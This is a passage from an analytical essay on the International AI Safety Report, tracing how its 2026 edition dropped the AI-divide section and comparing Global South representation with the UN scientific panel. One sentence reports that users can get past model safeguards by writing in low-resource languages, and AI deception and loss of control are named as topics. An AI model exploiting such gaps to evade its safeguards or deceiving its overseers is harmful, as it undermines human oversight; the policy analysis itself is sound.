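The interim report has two notes of disagreement, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, and neither is about the AI divide. In the first, he objected that the tone was "excessively negative" and might leave policymakers thinking that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. In the second, he asked for future editions to cover AI's effects on education and democracy, possible regulation, and assessments of human rights.

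The January 2025 report appears to have printed no differing views. It has no section for them, and the acronyms, glossary and references come right after the conclusion. The footnote that recurs in the opening pages only refers readers to Bengio's update on recent AI advances.

In both editions, the contributors stated that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but they did not attribute most of the disagreements to named people or countries.

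The interim report's mention of power cuts shows how hard it is to interpret a nominee's silence. Ajala may have read the passage in draft and agreed with it, he may have requested it himself and so had no reason to print a note, or he may have been busy and never read that page. The published report would look the same in all three cases. Carvalho described regular reviews in which each expert had to suggest changes, so the third explanation is less likely in Carvalho's case, but there is no comparable account from the other five countries.

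Even when an objection was printed, it is hard to tell whether it affected the next edition. The January 2025 report opens with a new statement that AI helps people and organisations "most of the time, in most applications". This could be a response to Seoighe's complaint about tone, but other readers may have made the same complaint. The report has no separate section on the human rights assessments he requested.

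## The narrower 2026 report and the question of Global South influence

The January 2025 edition had a four-page section on the AI divide. The February 2026 edition has only scattered passages on the subject, although some contain better evidence on adoption than the old section did. Nobody has published what the six African and Latin American nominees thought of the change.

### Why the scope narrowed

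Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Its chapter on risks covers criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. In a footnote, they say that the previous edition was broader and covered issues "such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". These are only examples, and the divide is not among them, so a new reader would not guess that the previous edition covered it.

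In his foreword, Bengio says that he narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation". He argues that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other work, including a new UN scientific panel on AI. The report adds that the Bletchley Declaration singled out risks at the frontier, but acknowledges that it also recognised broader concerns, such as human rights and fairness, which the report leaves to others.

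The foreword doesn't say who was consulted. The panel advises on scope, so he probably consulted the nominees. Uncertainty does little to explain why the divide was removed, since the January 2025 edition had already acknowledged that nobody knew its full size. The real reason must be that the divide is not a risk from the most capable systems.

Leaving wider harms to the UN was reasonable but early. The planning phase for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025. Governments had agreed in September 2024 to create a UN panel, but the General Assembly did not set it up until August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026, the month the narrower report came out. The UN panel published its first findings in July 2026, so for about five months neither body had an up-to-date section on the divide.

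### What the 2026 edition kept

The estimate of adoption below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America comes with a chart of rates by country, whereas the January 2025 edition relied largely on American figures. The chart's data come mostly from Microsoft Windows users, adjusted for differences in computer ownership and for use on phones. The estimates are probably least reliable where most people go online by phone, as in much of Africa.

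The section on jobs includes a paragraph on inequality between countries. In it, Bengio and colleagues repeat the earlier arguments about digital infrastructure and offshored services, and cite an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones.

The material on language is stronger. One evaluation of 83 languages found that models performed much worse in those with non-Latin scripts or few digital resources. In another study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. The report already makes a point similar to that of the imagined nominee who wanted to add "in English" to a sentence about errors. It also notes that users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was rare in its training data. Poor language coverage is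 therefore a security problem even for people who speak only English.

The 2026 edition complicates the January 2025 claim that rising costs are the main reason for the R&D divide. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but developers can now use distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reportedly spent about $10,000 on fine-tuning one model this way, not counting its initial training. A university in Nairobi might afford that, but it would still depend on a teacher model that someone else had built.

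### Newer figures on adoption and computing power

The adoption gap has grown since the report came out. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) found that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South used generative AI in the second half of 2025, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026) reported 27.5% and 15.4% for the first quarter of 2026, a gap of 12.1 points. The proportional change is much smaller, because use grew by about 11% in the North and 9% in the South.

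Averages also hide large differences within Africa. South Africa had the continent's highest rate at 23.1%, according to iAfrica's account of the same Microsoft data. Namibia and Botswana were at about 15%. Nigeria was at 10.1%, just above the report's figure for much of the continent. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives rates of 31.3% for the United States and 17.8% worldwide.

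These numbers are easy to misread when compared with others. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that 53% of the world's population has used generative AI tools. Someone who tried a chatbot once in 2024 might count towards that figure but not towards Microsoft's quarterly one.

Computing power is much more concentrated than AI use. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN body to which Bengio's report left coverage of the wider harms, estimated that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. The remaining 10% covers the rest of the world, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf, and the panel gives no separate figures for Africa or Latin America.

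In model production, too, China is catching up with the United States, while other countries as a group are not. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The American share fell from 64.5% in 2024 to about 55%, and China's rose from 24.2% to about 33%. The share of all other countries stayed at roughly 12%.

### Who contributed, and in what role

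The table counts contributors by the institution listed beside their names, and panel members by the government that nominated them.

| Role | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers at African or Latin American institutions | 0 | 0 | 0 of 33 |
| Senior advisers at such institutions | 3 | 3 | 2 of 24 |
| Panel nominees from the two regions | 6 | 6 | 6 of 32 |
| Outside reviewing organisations from the two regions | None listed | At least 3 | At least 6 of 48 |

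A fair number of people from Africa and Latin America comment on the text, but none of them write it. Of their three senior advisers on the earlier editions, Teresa Ludermir and Alvaro Soto stayed on. Olubayo Adekanmbi is not on the 2026 list, so that edition had no senior adviser at an African institution.

The growth came from outside reviewers. In 2026 they included the African Centre for Technology Studies and Qhala from Kenya, the Certa Foundation and Digital Umuganda from Rwanda, and the Equiano Institute, which works on AI in Africa. The only Latin American organisation seems to have been the EON Institute, from Mexico. The report lists these organisations without their countries, so the counts are minimums. It also lists dozens of informal reviewers without their affiliations, and the table leaves them out.

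Affiliation is a poor guide to what a person knows. Jane Munga, a senior adviser in 2026, is listed at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, so she is not counted in the table. But Carnegie published Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under its Africa Program. Chinasa Okolo, who worked on the earlier passages about under-represented languages, is not counted either, because the first two editions listed her at the Brookings Institution.

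Okolo was not among the writers in 2026. She may have left because the section was dropped, since a report that no longer covers the divide has less need for a specialist in it. That is at least as likely as the section being dropped because she left.

A count by origin would need personal details that the lists do not give. It would also measure something different, since a Kenyan researcher in Washington can explain what happens in Nairobi during a power cut but does not have to run an AI lab through one.

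### A real voice, or seats without power

Very little published criticism deals directly with how the report treats Africa and Latin America. Most of the relevant literature is about AI governance in general, and most people who praise the report's inclusiveness worked on it or represent governments that supported it.

Singer and Munga call the report "the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date". Scott Singer was one of its writers. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, wrote in a foreword that it came from "strong collaboration across countries, organisations, civil society and industry partners". They have an interest in saying so, but there is a good case for their view, because people can improve a text without writing it. Six nominees, two Latin American professors, and organisations in Nairobi and Kigali had the chance to read the consolidated draft, so several people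 could have noticed if a passage was wrong about Kenya. The writers also had good reason to listen, since an avoidable mistake about Kenya would be embarrassing in a report presented as international.

This shows that the regions could correct the text, but not that they could decide what it covered, which is the main concern of critics of the wider system. Okolo and Raji's complaint about ready-drafted agreements is not specifically about this report, but it fits the order of events here, since reviewers saw a consolidated draft only after Bengio had settled the scope.

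The nominees may have had an earlier chance during the consultation. The published text is compatible with all six having argued for keeping the section and lost, which would give the critics a strong case. It is also compatible with the nominees having agreed that the UN was a better place for the section, in which case its removal would be a sign of influence.

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) object that the report's January 2025 edition concentrated on frontier models and set no research directions for evaluating AI in the Global South, and that two later updates did not change this. They found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of working AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms. Galdon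 Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, audited a system that one Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children for welfare risk, and found that it largely detected poverty.

Parts of this criticism are wrong. It misattributes the report to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test advanced models. A program that only scores children for welfare risk is also not general-purpose AI, so no edition would have covered it. Eticas carries out audits, so it would benefit if funders paid for more of them.

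Galdon Clavell and Magaard's best argument is that in much of the Global South, institutions built around frontier models provide the only scrutiny of AI. Richer countries also have regulators, auditors and researchers who examine ordinary systems, so a review that covers only the frontier leaves them less exposed. If this is right, a narrow scope is worse for Rwanda than for the UK.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a UN count in which 118 of 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. By that standard, the six countries are unusually well placed. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) notes that Kenya is the only African member of the network of safety institutes, and proposes an African institute that would test AI systems and argue for the continent's priorities abroad. Such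 an institute could also give nominees studies to support an objection.

India described AI safety in its own terms in a foreword to the 2026 edition, "Enabling equitable access to AI for all", by Ashwini Vaishnaw, its minister for electronics and information technology. Vaishnaw ties safety for India and the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness, and says that responsible openness of models, fair access to computing power and data, and international cooperation are essential. The report itself has no section on fair access to computing power. India had a foreword because it was about to host the AI Impact Summit, where the organisers would present the report. No African or Latin American minister had one.

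### The case for a narrow report

Bengio holds that a narrower report helps everyone and leaves the wider harms to a better-placed body. The dangers in the 2026 edition cross borders. Someone could use a model to help make a biological weapon in one country and release it in another, and a hospital in Lagos can suffer a cyberattack whether or not its staff use AI. The UN panel considers the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because it has fewer local means to resist and recover from it. A ministry with no AI safety staff may therefore gain more from a rigorous account of these risks than a British ministry, which can consult the UK's own institute.

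Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and two of his senior advisers, Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are members. It would be odd for such overlapping groups to duplicate each other's work with two long accounts of the divide in the same year. The UN panel has already relied on the safety report, citing it on subjects such as the difficulty of making policy before the evidence is available.

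The division of labour is less tidy than this suggests, because the UN panel also covers cyberattacks, deception by AI systems and loss of control. Both bodies now assess frontier risks, but only the UN panel assesses the divide. The arrangement also depends on officials reading both documents, because the safety report describes in detail how models behave under testing but covers much less about why some countries have so few people who could test them.

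Some developing-country advocates have already turned to the UN. In April, the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, published a paper that set out those countries' priorities on AI's impacts, benefit-sharing and governance, and recommended how the UN panel could address them (South Centre, 2026).

### How the UN panel compares

Eight of the UN panel's 40 members are nationals of African countries and three are from Latin America, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page. Africans and Latin Americans thus hold just over a quarter of the seats, compared with just under a fifth on Bengio's panel. The UN panel also has one Caribbean member, Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis. Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Nigeria have members on both panels. Kenya and Rwanda have members only on Bengio's, while South Africa,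 Egypt and Ethiopia each have one member on the UN's and none on Bengio's.

A fair objection to this count is that many of the members work in the Global North. Half of the African members do: Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt is at ETH Zürich, Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal at Princeton, Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie University in Canada, and Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso at the University of Luxembourg. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia works in Kenya, but for Microsoft. Vukosi Marivate and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende are at universities in South Africa and Uganda.

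The objection weakens the comparison but does not overturn it. Bissyandé also co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso, so working abroad has not cut him off from research at home. At least five members work in Africa or Latin America: Tadesse, Marivate, Nakatumba Nabende, Ludermir, and Loreto Bravo of Chile. The safety report has never listed a writer at an institution in either region.

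The UN panel's members write its report themselves. They had full discretion over its content and serve in a personal capacity rather than for their governments. Marivate shares responsibility for the text and can propose a paragraph on African languages, while Nigeria's nominee to Bengio's panel can only suggest one to the writers. But the UN panel's 40 authors still have to reach a broad consensus, though no member has to endorse the report in full.

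Their preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, treats the divide as a central finding. It defines the divide as unequal access to AI and unequal capacity to influence how AI develops. The panel breaks this capacity down into infrastructure, talent and the ability to govern. A country that relies on foreign models and cloud services may have access to AI but lose practical control over its safeguards and how well it suits local needs.

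The UN panel also acknowledges that studies of AI's effects come mostly from high-income, English-speaking settings, and that economic studies are skewed towards large firms and formal jobs. It warns that policies based on these studies may not work in the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. The imagined nominee's subsection on minority languages would have failed because of the same gap in evidence, but the UN panel could at least report the gap as one of its findings.

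Its evidence on benefits is mixed. Health workers in Rwanda responded well to an AI tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, and studies in Kenya found better outcomes from similar support in English. But in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel concludes that access alone does not bring equal benefits, because countries also need data, skills and working institutions.

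The UN panel has not yet covered every topic that the safety report dropped. The 2024 interim report included data annotation as part of "ghost work." The panel's preliminary report mentions it mainly in a list of evidence gaps, as one link in a global supply chain that needs further study, and contains very little about copyright. The panel plans to publish its next annual report in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.
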